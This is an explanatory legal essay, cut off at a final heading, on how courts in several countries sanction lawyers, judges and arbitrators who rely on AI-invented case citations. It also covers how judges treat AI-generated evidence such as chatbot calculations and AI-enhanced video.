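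Bush found bad faith and used the court's inherent power to add fines, because Rule 38 allows a court to award only costs and lawyers' fees. Irion and Egli each had to pay $15,000, and they share responsibility for the other side's legal fees and twice its costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). Bush did not decide whether AI had produced the citations, because lawyers must read and verify every citation whatever its source. The fine in *Fletcher* was only $2,500, but Hersh had at least answered the judges' questions, though evasively.

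Lawyers can also lose the right to practise. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, on 24 November 2026. Wilson had sued the city of Cleveland on behalf of a security company and cited four invented cases. When the federal judge asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she first offered three other cases, some with similar names, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. In October 2025 the judge ordered her to pay $7,500.

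The Ohio suspension was for more than the four cases. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, including a roofing dispute that Wilson had neglected. The clients in that dispute later won $625,000 from her for malpractice (professional negligence). The $7,500 penalty is therefore a better guide than the suspension to how courts treat invented citations.

### The two English cases

English judges can refer lawyers to a special hearing of the High Court, which has an inherent power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to the courts. On 6 June, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) gave a single judgment on two such referrals in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*. English solicitors usually deal with the client and hire a barrister to draft legal arguments and present them in court.

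Frederick Ayinde challenged the London Borough of Haringey for not giving him temporary housing while it reviewed a decision on his case. His solicitors, the charity Haringey Law Centre, hired Sarah Forey, a barrister in her training year. Forey cited five cases that do not exist. One, *El Gendi*, had the citation number of a real case about a charity's property taxes. She also wrote that the law requires councils to provide such housing, when the statute says only that they "may".

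In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times and did not get them. She then drafted a reply for the law centre to send, calling the citations "cosmetic errors" and saying that no further explanation was due. At a hearing in April she told Mr Justice Ritchie, by his account, that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list of them, and had dragged *El Gendi* from the list into her document. He rejected this because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each to the council, which had by then housed Ayinde.

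Forey later denied saying that she kept a box of copies. She also denied using AI for legal research, but said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Kher notes in the *New Law Journal* that this could happen, because many public search tools now contain generative AI. Forey's lawyers offered no evidence that the five cases had come from such a summary. She had deleted the list on the advice of a senior colleague.

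In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on legal research that Al-Haroun had done himself with AI tools and other online sources. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the other cases cited did not contain the quoted words or support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge they were citing it to. Both men admitted what had happened and apologised.

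#### What English courts can do

Sharp listed the court's powers, from public criticism to a referral to the police. She thought criticism alone would rarely be enough and a judge should usually report the lawyer to the professional regulator. A judge can also strike out a case, which ends it without a trial.

A wasted costs order, like the one Ritchie made, requires lawyers to pay costs that their conduct has caused another party. Negligence is enough, so an English judge can make a lawyer pay without finding bad faith, which Castel and Failla had to find. Forey denied using AI, and Ritchie could not tell whether she had. He made the order anyway, finding that she had put the cases in her document without caring whether they existed.

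Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison. It requires proof that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, decided in January 2025, two self-represented litigants had cited a fake case summary. Mr Justice Kerr decided "somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings because he doubted that a judge could be sure they had known it was fake.

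A lawyer who deliberately uses false material to interfere with justice commits the crime of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Long before chatbots, one barrister was sentenced to 12 months in prison for having someone else put a fake authority before a court, and he was disbarred in 2008.

#### Why the court did not pursue contempt

Sharp thought Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and then untruthfully denied it in a signed statement. Either would be contempt, so there were grounds to begin proceedings. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that Forey copied an AI summary without recognising it as one, in which case her denial might have been honest. Sharp gave this possibility little weight because Forey's lawyers had not directly argued it.

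Even so, the court did not begin contempt proceedings. The disputed facts would have been hard to settle in a short hearing, and a case against Forey alone could not have examined the people who had trained and supervised her. She was very junior, working in difficult circumstances, and already faced public criticism and an investigation by her regulator. Sharp added that the decision was not a precedent and that her main concern was for lawyers to understand the consequences of unchecked AI research.

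Hussain's conduct did not meet the threshold for contempt, because the court accepted that he had not known the citations were false. They included an invented decision attributed to Dias herself, which someone trying to deceive her would have been very unlikely to cite. The court reported Hussain and the head of the law centre to the solicitors' regulator, and Forey to the barristers' regulator.

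In a later English trade mark appeal, the decision-maker held that litigants without lawyers also have a duty not to mislead by citing fabricated authorities, with or without AI, according to Keystone Law's *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI*. They may face sanctions for breaching this duty, but not for an honest mistake about what a real case decided.

### Who in a team answers for a filing

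In *Lexos*, every lawyer who signed the filings had broken Rule 11. In the Alabama case, Manasco looked at what each lawyer had done. Matthew Reeves had added ChatGPT's citations to the motions, knowing that this broke his firm's policy. According to News From The States, he told her that he was "the only one responsible" and asked her not to punish his colleagues. She still punished two of them, William Cranford and William Lunsford, who had also signed off on the work. She released two other lawyers and the firm without sanction.

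Lawyers from another state often need local counsel, a lawyer licensed where the court sits, to file their documents. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules through a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that the third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge still found a breach, so receiving the brief late did not excuse him from checking it. LoDuca had also filed another lawyer's work in *Mata*, but he later swore to a false account of it.

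Citations can go unchecked when each lawyer assumes that someone else has checked them. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case that Sharp summarised, lawyers at K&L Gates did not check research they had received before using it. When the judge questioned two of the citations, they removed those and refiled the brief with about six other AI errors still in it. Haringey Law Centre had never checked the cases its barristers cited. Its head, Victor Amadigwe, told the court it had not occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that do not exist.

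Sharp cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had followed instructions and passed each of the council's letters to Forey or Amadigwe. Amadigwe was at fault because he did too little after the council told him clearly that the cases did not exist. In the Al-Haroun case, a barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application without pointing out the fake citations. The court did not report him to his regulator, partly because he had not put the material before the judge.

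Sharp also said that managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers (the groups in which self-employed barristers share premises and staff) must take practical steps to ensure that everyone they are responsible for understands and follows the rules on AI. At future hearings the court may ask whether they have done so. Forey said that nobody had checked her written work. Her chambers disputed this, and Sharp asked the regulator to look into her supervision. Sharp also sent the judgment to the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors and invited them to consider urgently what more they should do, because published guidance had not been enough.

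### Whether a client should lose for a lawyer's fault

Failla did not find that Affable itself had done anything wrong. She relied on *Link v. Wabash*, a 1962 US Supreme Court decision that treats a lawyer as the client's agent and binds the client to what the lawyer does. If clients could always escape their lawyers' mistakes, the other side would have to bear the extra delay and work, even though it did not choose the lawyer.

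The client may be able to recover the loss from the lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggested that Affable's remedy would be a malpractice suit. But a client who wins such a suit can collect only what the lawyer or an insurer can pay. By Wilson's disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid nothing towards the penalties courts had ordered, and she owed more than $647,000 in judgments, most of it to the clients from the roofing dispute.

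The default judgment in *Flycatcher* is also in tension with Rule 11, which bars judges from fining a client for a lawyer's unsupported legal arguments. Affable will not pay a fine, but it will owe damages even though no judge has considered its defence.

Failla wrote that she had considered lesser penalties, but she did not explain why removing Feldman would have been insufficient. Removing him would have dealt with her concern that he would do it again. Manasco removed the lawyers in her case after Butler Snow had asked her to spare its client, as ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings* reported. She paused the case for 30 days so that the state could hire new lawyers, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge removes attorneys from Alabama DOC lawsuit after AI fabricated citations* (2025). Such a pause delays the other side, but a judge can make the disqualified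 lawyer pay for the delay.

Other courts have also treated the two questions separately. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit cancelled sanctions of about $33,000 against Hersh's colleague a month before it fined Hersh. The federal judge in Wilson's case declined to hold her client in contempt. New York's state courts can reopen a default when the client was not to blame. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2026), an appeals court did so in *Cross v Lee*, an August 2026 case that did not involve AI, partly because the defendants had relied on their lawyer's assurances that he was handling the case.

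Ending a case is easier to justify when the litigant is personally at fault. In May 2025 an English judge struck out the appeal of Bandla, a former solicitor challenging his removal from the profession. Bandla had himself cited 25 cases that do not exist, and he never withdrew them. A client who knows about a lawyer's false citations and keeps the lawyer anyway is in a similar position, but a client may not know about them. The judge in Wilson's case ordered her to give her client a copy of the sanctions order. Warning the client in this way before considering a default judgment gives the client a chance to change lawyers.

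### Whether penalties deter

Manasco argued that fabricated authority requires "substantially greater accountability" than the reprimands and modest fines other courts had imposed, as ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reported. The rise in recorded cases appears to support her. Elrod found 239 American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in February 2026, and by October the database had 587.

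However, a rising count does not show that penalties have failed, because lawyers are also using AI more. If courts catch fabricated citations in 200 of 100,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and in 400 of 300,000 the next, the count has doubled but the rate has fallen by a third. Opponents and judges have also become more suspicious since *Mata*, so they probably catch a larger share of the errors.

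Some lawyers carry on after a warning. Feldman cited another invented case while waiting for a hearing about the earlier ones. In June 2025 a judge in another case found that Hersh had acted recklessly and warned her that similar conduct would probably cost her money. As her firm's managing attorney, she swore that the firm had taken steps to reinforce professional standards. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reported that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings in August 2026. But lawyers who read about a fine and started checking their citations do not appear in court rulings, so a collection of rulings will make deterrence look weak.

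Larger fines alone may not do much to deter unchecked filings. A lawyer who believes that a citation is real does not expect a penalty for using it. Reeves knew the risk and his firm's rules, but apparently did not expect these citations to be false. Penalties are also uncertain, since only about a fifth of the American entries involving lawyers in October recorded a professional sanction. Most American entries involve people without lawyers, who are unlikely to follow news about lawyers' discipline.

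Penalties probably have more influence on how lawyers respond once someone finds the error. Hersh, Feldman, Irion and Egli made their positions worse by evading questions, while the Delaware local counsel and Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, accepted responsibility and avoided fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, however, the Butler Snow lawyers confirmed that the citations were invented and apologised, but Manasco still removed them from the case. Her approach may make lawyers check more carefully, but it also gives a lawyer who discovers a false citation less reason to admit it.

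Courts could measure the effect of heavier penalties by running a citation checker over a random sample of filings each year. This would show what share of filings cite invented cases, including citations that no opponent or judge had noticed.

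## Invented cases in a judge's order: Payne v. State

In *Payne v. State*, a murder case, a Georgia trial judge issued an order that cited invented cases. The errors came to light six months later at the state's highest court. Justice Benjamin Land (2026) wrote the court's 5 May decision on them. In *Mata* and *Flycatcher*, opponents and judges caught the invented cases before any ruling relied on them.

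Hannah Payne shot and killed Kenneth Herring during a traffic dispute in 2019. She said she had acted in self-defence, while prosecutors described her as a vigilante. She was sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years and asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney (a local prosecutor) in Clayton County, opposed the request. Leslie used AI to draft her briefs and a proposed order for the judge, and did not check the citations. The judge refused a new trial on 12 September 2025 in an order that, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026), adopted much of Leslie's draft, including fabricated citations.

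Payne appealed, arguing that her trial lawyer had been ineffective. The hearing on 18 March 2026 began with that argument. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* recounts how the justices then revealed that some cases in the prosecution's brief and the trial judge's order were fictitious or irrelevant. Leslie replied that she did not believe the citations had been in the version she submitted, and that the order "was revised". The justices pointed out that the same cases were in her own briefs.

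Two days later the justices ordered the state to explain nine citations. Leslie then admitted using AI. She identified 12 more cases, cited in her trial court briefs, that did not support her points, and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court. The court itself found another bad citation. At least 11 of the false or misdescribed citations had appeared in the trial judge's order.

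The court barred Leslie from appearing before it for six months. To return, she must complete 12 extra hours of training in ethics, brief writing and the use of AI, and then apply for reinstatement. She can still appear in other courts, but her office had already suspended her and filed a grievance with the State Bar, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026). The court also admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented on that point because the district attorney had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies.

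The court vacated, or cancelled, the order refusing a new trial and told the trial court to write another. The ruling leaves Payne's conviction in place, and the justices did not decide whether her trial lawyer had been ineffective. No new order appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Orders drafted by one side

American trial judges often ask lawyers for a proposed order, which the judge can sign, edit or reject. This saves time and does little harm in routine matters, such as extending a deadline. In a contested case it can remove a check, because a judge who writes the reasons has to look up the cases that support them and would find that an invented one doesn't exist. Signing the prosecutor's draft lets the judge skip that work, and any mistakes in the draft then have the authority of a court order.

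Land "strongly encourage[d]" trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that a lawyer may have used AI to write them. He did not require any particular check, but he ruled that neither side's lawyers may draft the new order in Payne's case.

### An arbitrator's award in Quebec

In the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan reviewed a ruling by an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose instead of a court. A care provider, Centre de Santé Osman, had claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for a period when the centre had beds available but no residents. The authority refused to pay in 2021. Osman's trade association gave formal notice of the dispute almost three years later, although the contract allowed only 90 days.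 In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

Jeanniot supported his reasoning with one article and four decisions. The article could not be found, and the four decisions did not exist.

A Quebec court may not overturn an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Sheehan noted that an appeal court had already upheld a similar notice requirement, so Jeanniot's result was permissible. Sheehan annulled the award anyway, on 22 April 2026, because Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had agreed to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten people, and they were entitled to that person's own judgment. An arbitrator may use research assistants but must remain responsible for the reasons. Sheehan cited an observation by Quebec's Court of Appeal that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write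 down the reasons for it.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that Jeanniot had handed the decision to AI. No expert testified that he had used AI, and Sheehan relied on the fictitious references. Jeanniot could have made up his own mind and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. But Sheehan thought the breach had probably affected the outcome, because Jeanniot might have reconsidered if he had looked for the cases and found none.

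Sheehan added that minor use of AI, or a false reference on a less important issue, might not justify annulment. On an ordinary appeal, a court might uphold a correct decision. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who could still find that Osman's claim came too late. In *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), the Canadian law firm BLG interprets the ruling as guidance for judges as well as arbitrators.

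### The Indian rule that such a decision is void

The Supreme Court of India allowed no such distinctions in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). In August 2024 a company law tribunal in Mumbai opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's bank loan. The tribunal relied on six supposed Supreme Court decisions. An appeal tribunal listed the same six in September 2025 and upheld the order. When a suspended director of Essel appealed again, the Supreme Court looked up the six decisions. Three of the citations did not exist. The other three led to real judgments, but the paragraphs quoted from them were invented.

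The bank swore that its lawyers had never cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside both orders. It held that a decision must be set aside "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material" enters the process, whether or not the material affects the result. The court sent the case back without saying who should win, asked the tribunal to decide it within two weeks if possible, and told the parties to change nothing in the meantime.

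India's Supreme Court had been moving towards this position for months. *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* (Nidhi, 2026) explains that the Andhra Pradesh High Court had upheld a junior judge's order that relied on fake cases, accepting that the judge had acted in good faith. In March, Telangana Today's *Supreme Court flags use of fake AI verdicts by trial court* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court regarded such a decision as misconduct, not merely a mistake. In May the Supreme Court asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, for an expert panel on fake judgments, according to the Tribune's *Supreme Court asks BCI to form expert panel* (2026). In July it again told the council to form a committee and propose disciplinary rules.

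The Indian rule is easy to apply, and it spares appeal judges from guessing how a fake case influenced the original decision. But the winning party, in that case the bank, has to argue its case again because of the tribunal's research, which it did not control. The rule also gives every losing party a reason to search a sound judgment for one false quotation. Sheehan's approach, which asks how much the false material mattered, seems fairer when the rest of the reasoning can stand without it. In *Payne*, there were so many bad citations that Land cancelled the order without discussing whether its conclusion was right.

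### Two federal orders withdrawn in 2025

Two American federal judges withdrew their orders after lawyers pointed out errors. On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, in New Jersey, refused to dismiss an investors' lawsuit against CorMedix. His opinion misattributed quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. On 20 July Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* reported that his order named the wrong parties and quoted terms that are not in the law.

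Wingate at first refused to say what had happened, writing that "No further explanation is warranted." Both judges explained themselves in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals (2025) blamed a law school intern, who had used ChatGPT for research against the rules of the judge's chambers (his office and staff). Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order. Each judge said that an early draft of his order had gone onto the public record by mistake, before the usual citation checks. Neither said whether he had read the draft before it was issued.

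Wingate replaced his original order with a corrected one on 23 July. Neals later issued a final opinion and acknowledged in a footnote that the court had released a preliminary draft by mistake. Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Grassley wanted the originals restored to keep the history visible. Leaving them on the record with a clear "withdrawn" label would have met both concerns.

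Neals now has a written ban on generative AI for legal research and drafting. Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. Printing the cases is a more reliable safeguard against invented ones than a ban, because it works without knowing who used AI. A trial judge could ask for the same attachments with a proposed order like Leslie's.

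### How many federal judges use AI

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed judges about their use of AI. They counted 1,738 active federal judges, leaving out the Supreme Court and some specialist courts, and drew a random sample of 502. They sampled bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges separately so that each group had its proper share. In December 2025 they emailed a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 judges (22.3%) responded.

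Of these, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, including 19.6% who used them "rarely". Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. The judges preferred products made for lawyers over general chatbots.

Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This accounts for chance in who answered, but not for the possibility that the 390 judges who did not answer differ from those who did. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to respond, or judges who use it may have preferred not to say so. About 69 respondents had used an AI tool. The share of the whole sample would be 14% if none of the other 390 had used one, 38% if they had done so at half the respondents' rate, and 91% if all of them had.

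A majority is therefore plausible but not established. The survey shows that AI is already used in the work of dozens of federal judges. It shows almost nothing about appeals judges, because only six answered. Its figures for clerks and interns are also uncertain, because judges may not know what their staff do, as Neals discovered.

Random selection still makes this survey more informative than a survey of enthusiasts. A National Center for State Courts study of judges already identified as early adopters found that all of them used generative AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

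A third of the judges who answered allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20.4% banned it, 17.6% discouraged it without a ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Court administrators had not offered training to 45.5% of respondents, and another 15.7% were unsure whether it had been offered.

### Who can discipline a judge

Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and a lawyer cannot demand that a judge explain an error. The usual remedy is to ask for a correction or to appeal, which can undo the order but does not punish anyone.

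Anyone may complain about a federal judge's conduct to the chief judge of the regional appeals court. The chief judge can dismiss the complaint, close it because the judge has already corrected the problem, or send it to a committee for investigation. A complainant can ask a council of judges to review a dismissal. Much can depend on the judge's promises. In a Second Circuit matter unrelated to AI, a complaint about abusive treatment of staff ended when the judge agreed to corrective action, and a later complaint alleged that the action had not worked. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

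Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor, told Law360 that citing nonexistent decisions breaches a judge's duty to work competently and diligently, whether or not AI is the cause. But he thought it "highly unlikely" that Neals or Wingate would face sanctions for one incident. State judges run a greater risk, because many states have a separate body to discipline them. Georgia's is the Judicial Qualifications Commission, and Land noted that his ruling did not affect any proceedings the commission might bring. The Supreme Court did not sanction the trial judge in *Payne*.

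Judges need some protection from punishment, or they might fear making unpopular rulings. That is a good reason for leniency when a judge misreads a difficult case, but a weaker one when a judge signs an order without checking whether the cases it cites exist.

### What courts tell their own judges

On 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's faulty order, the federal courts issued interim guidance on AI to judges and staff, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described in a letter to Grassley. The guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and urges "extreme caution" on new legal questions. It says users should verify all output independently, remain accountable for it and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. These are recommendations, and individual courts can decide which tasks AI may be used for.

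The Canadian Judicial Council's September 2024 guidelines, quoted by Sheehan, are firmer in forbidding judges to delegate decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program, but they do not rule out AI for other work. A complete ban would be hard to enforce because ordinary research services now include AI. Neals exempts such tools from his policy where their AI features are unavoidable.

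### Whether judges should use these tools

The best argument for using AI is the volume of material judges have to read. A federal judge writing in *Judging AI* (2025) thought it might be useful in a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, judges suggested using AI to summarise exhibits, draft timelines and decipher handwritten filings from people without lawyers. One judge, who handles 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, doubted they could spot invented citations unless the opposing lawyers did. Another was considering using AI to check that cited cases are real.

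AI summaries also need checking. A survey respondent had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Looking up citations would not catch this error, and a judge who has to reread the whole transcript to find it saves little time. Other respondents feared that clerks who rely on AI will never learn to research and reason for themselves.

Sheehan listed further risks, including bias, leaks of confidential deliberations and loss of public trust. Some of his technical claims are too broad. He described AI as following rigid programmed logic, but language models can give different answers to the same question. He also wrote that AI tools absorb whatever users enter and may reveal it to others, which is true of some services but not all. In *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, Sara Blake (2026) draws a stricter conclusion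 from his ruling than he did, as her title indicates.

Better models and routine citation checks can reduce the number of invented cases, but they do not resolve the objection that the parties are entitled to a decision by the person appointed to make it. This objection has little force when a program sorts exhibits or checks citations, but it is much stronger when the program drafts the judge's reasons, because a judge who starts from a fluent draft may never test the conclusion by trying to justify it.

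## AI output offered as proof: Matter of Weber and State v. Puloka

Some of the evidence that lawyers offer in court now comes from AI, and two trial judges rejected such evidence in 2024. In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Jonathan Schopf (2024) rejected a damages calculation that an expert had checked with a chatbot. In *State v. Puloka*, a judge in Washington State excluded a phone video that AI software had sharpened.

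### Three answers to one question

Michael Weber died in 2003 and left money in trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust came to own a property on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which Susan sold in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen argued that she had kept it too long, partly because she liked to holiday there, and that the trust would have earned more by selling it and investing the money.

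His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by supposing that the trust had sold the property in 2004 and put $250,000 into a Vanguard index fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. At the hearing he could not remember what he had typed, did not know what sources Copilot had relied on and could not explain how it worked.

Schopf then asked Copilot himself what $250,000 invested in the same fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. One court computer returned $949,070.97, which did not match Ranson's figure. A second returned $948,209.63, and a third returned a little more than $951,000. The highest and lowest answers were about $2,800 apart, or just under 0.3%. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but thought that any difference cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

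The spread between the three answers is a fairly weak reason for doubt. They correspond to growth of between 8.64% and 8.66% a year over 16 years and a month, so a tiny change in the assumed return would account for the difference. Identical answers would not have proved much either, since they could all have been based on the same wrong return. More seriously, nobody could see which returns Copilot had used, or whether it had allowed for fees and taxes. If Ranson had put the fund's published returns into a spreadsheet, Susan Weber's lawyers could have checked them year by year.

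Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and whether its calculations were good enough for court. It replied that experts should verify them, which he took as a sign that its developers knew it needed human supervision. Asking Copilot about its own reliability is no more informative than asking a chatbot whether its citations are real.

Owen lost because Schopf found that he had not proved any breach of duty by his aunt. Schopf also rejected Ranson's calculations for several reasons besides his use of Copilot. The calculations began in 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008. Ranson's second report ignored the money from the actual sale. He had also skipped the analysis he described as the industry standard, saying it cost too much.

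Schopf nevertheless added a general rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI-generated evidence as such before offering it, and saying the court should hold a hearing on whether it is admissible. The rule does not bind other judges, and Schopf did not need it to decide the case. It is unclear whether the rule would have applied to Ranson, who said he used Copilot to check his figures, not to generate them.

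The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objected to a special rule for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can test the assumptions, and he thought a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. He seems to be right about expert witnesses. Some still need the reminder. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) reported in September on an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

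### General acceptance and reliability

The hearing Schopf had in mind is named after *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that excluded the results of an early lie-detector test. Under *Frye*, the judge asks whether specialists in the relevant field generally accept the expert's method. New York and Washington State still use this test. Federal courts dropped it after the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* and now apply Rule 702. Many states apply some version of that rule.

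Under Rule 702, the judge must examine the method more directly. The proponent must show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The judge can still consider whether specialists accept the method, but their acceptance is not decisive.

The two tests can give different results. A new method with excellent test results may satisfy Rule 702 years before a profession adopts it, while a generally accepted method may fail Rule 702 if it is applied to the wrong dates. Ranson would have failed the general acceptance test because he could not name a publication to support his claim that experts in his field accepted the use of AI for drafting reports. He would also have failed Rule 702, where the forgotten prompt and the 2004 start date would probably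 have been enough to exclude his figures.

Some AI software has passed the *Frye* test. Schopf contrasted Copilot with the DNA software in *People v. Wakefield*, a murder case that reached New York's highest court in 2022. The program, TrueAllele, compares how likely a mixed DNA sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it with how likely it would be if a stranger had. Experts explained its formulas and processes at a full *Frye* hearing and produced peer-reviewed articles about it, and the court found it generally accepted. Wakefield's lawyers never got the program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, so software can pass the test even when a defendant cannot fully inspect it.

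### The enhanced video in Puloka

Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021. He claimed self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury a phone video of the shooting that a video producer had enhanced with AI software from Topaz Labs. In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough of the King County Superior Court refused to admit the enhanced video.

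Ordinary software enlarges a picture by repeating or averaging the pixels, or dots of colour, that the camera recorded. AI enhancement software adds detail based on what it has learned from many examples about how sharp pictures tend to look. The result can be sharper than the original, but the added detail is a guess, so a blurred dark patch near someone's hand might become a phone or a gun.

A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the AI process had added about 16 times as many pixels as the original images contained. If so, about 94% of the pixels in the enhanced video would not have come from the phone. But any enlargement of that size adds as many pixels, so the number alone does not prove that the picture was misleading. It mattered more that no forensic expert had reviewed how the software generated the new pixels. The producer did not know what videos the developer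 had used to train the software, and he agreed that its methods were opaque.

To apply *Frye*, McCullough had to decide whose acceptance counted. Film and video producers routinely use AI enhancement tools, and the defence might have won if he had chosen them. He chose forensic video analysts, who examine recordings for use as evidence, and found that they had not accepted the tools. This was the better choice, because film-makers want a picture that looks good, even if it is less accurate than a jury needs.

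The judge also excluded the video under the ordinary rules on relevance and on evidence likely to confuse a jury. In his view, the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The ruling did not exclude the original recording.

A judge applying Rule 702 would probably have reached the same result on this evidence, but the defence would have had a clearer way to strengthen it. An expert could film staged scenes in high quality, degrade the recordings to match the phone video, enhance them and measure how often the software got hands, faces and objects wrong. A low error rate would be strong evidence of reliability under Rule 702, but under *Frye* the defence might still have to wait for forensic analysts to generally accept the method.

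### An expert's invented references in Kohls v. Ellison

In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration that cited two nonexistent academic articles and named the wrong authors for a third. The judge did not find fault with the expert's scientific method. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, and a state legislator had challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes meant to influence elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with the declaration, written by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation.

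Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had not noticed that it invented the references. He stood by his conclusions and asked to file a corrected declaration. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone, but she excluded the original and would not let the state replace it. Hancock had signed it under penalty of perjury, and she held that the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court.

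The references might have had little effect on his conclusions, but judges and juries rely on experts for matters they cannot easily check. An expert who has not checked his own sources gives them less reason to rely on him. Provinzino also suggested that a lawyer's reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now need to include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results. The exclusion did the state little harm, because she refused the same day to block the law while the case continued.

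### AI output without an expert

Ranson and Hancock were both expert witnesses, so the judges could question how they had worked. A police officer with no technical training might instead put a blurred photograph into a facial recognition program and testify that the program matched it to the defendant. The officer would offer no expert opinion and would only report what appeared on the screen.

Rule 702 does not clearly cover this. The committee of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts the federal evidence rules has been studying the problem since 2023. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), describes the concern about witnesses who have merely "pressed the button". Such a witness can authenticate the printout by confirming that it came from the program, but that does not show that the match is likely to be correct.

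The committee drafted a new Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, partly because Rule 702 had already been amended in 2023. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a human. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The committee voted eight to one to seek public comment, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, and published the draft in August 2025. It stressed that publication did not mean it expected to adopt the rule.

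### What the comments changed

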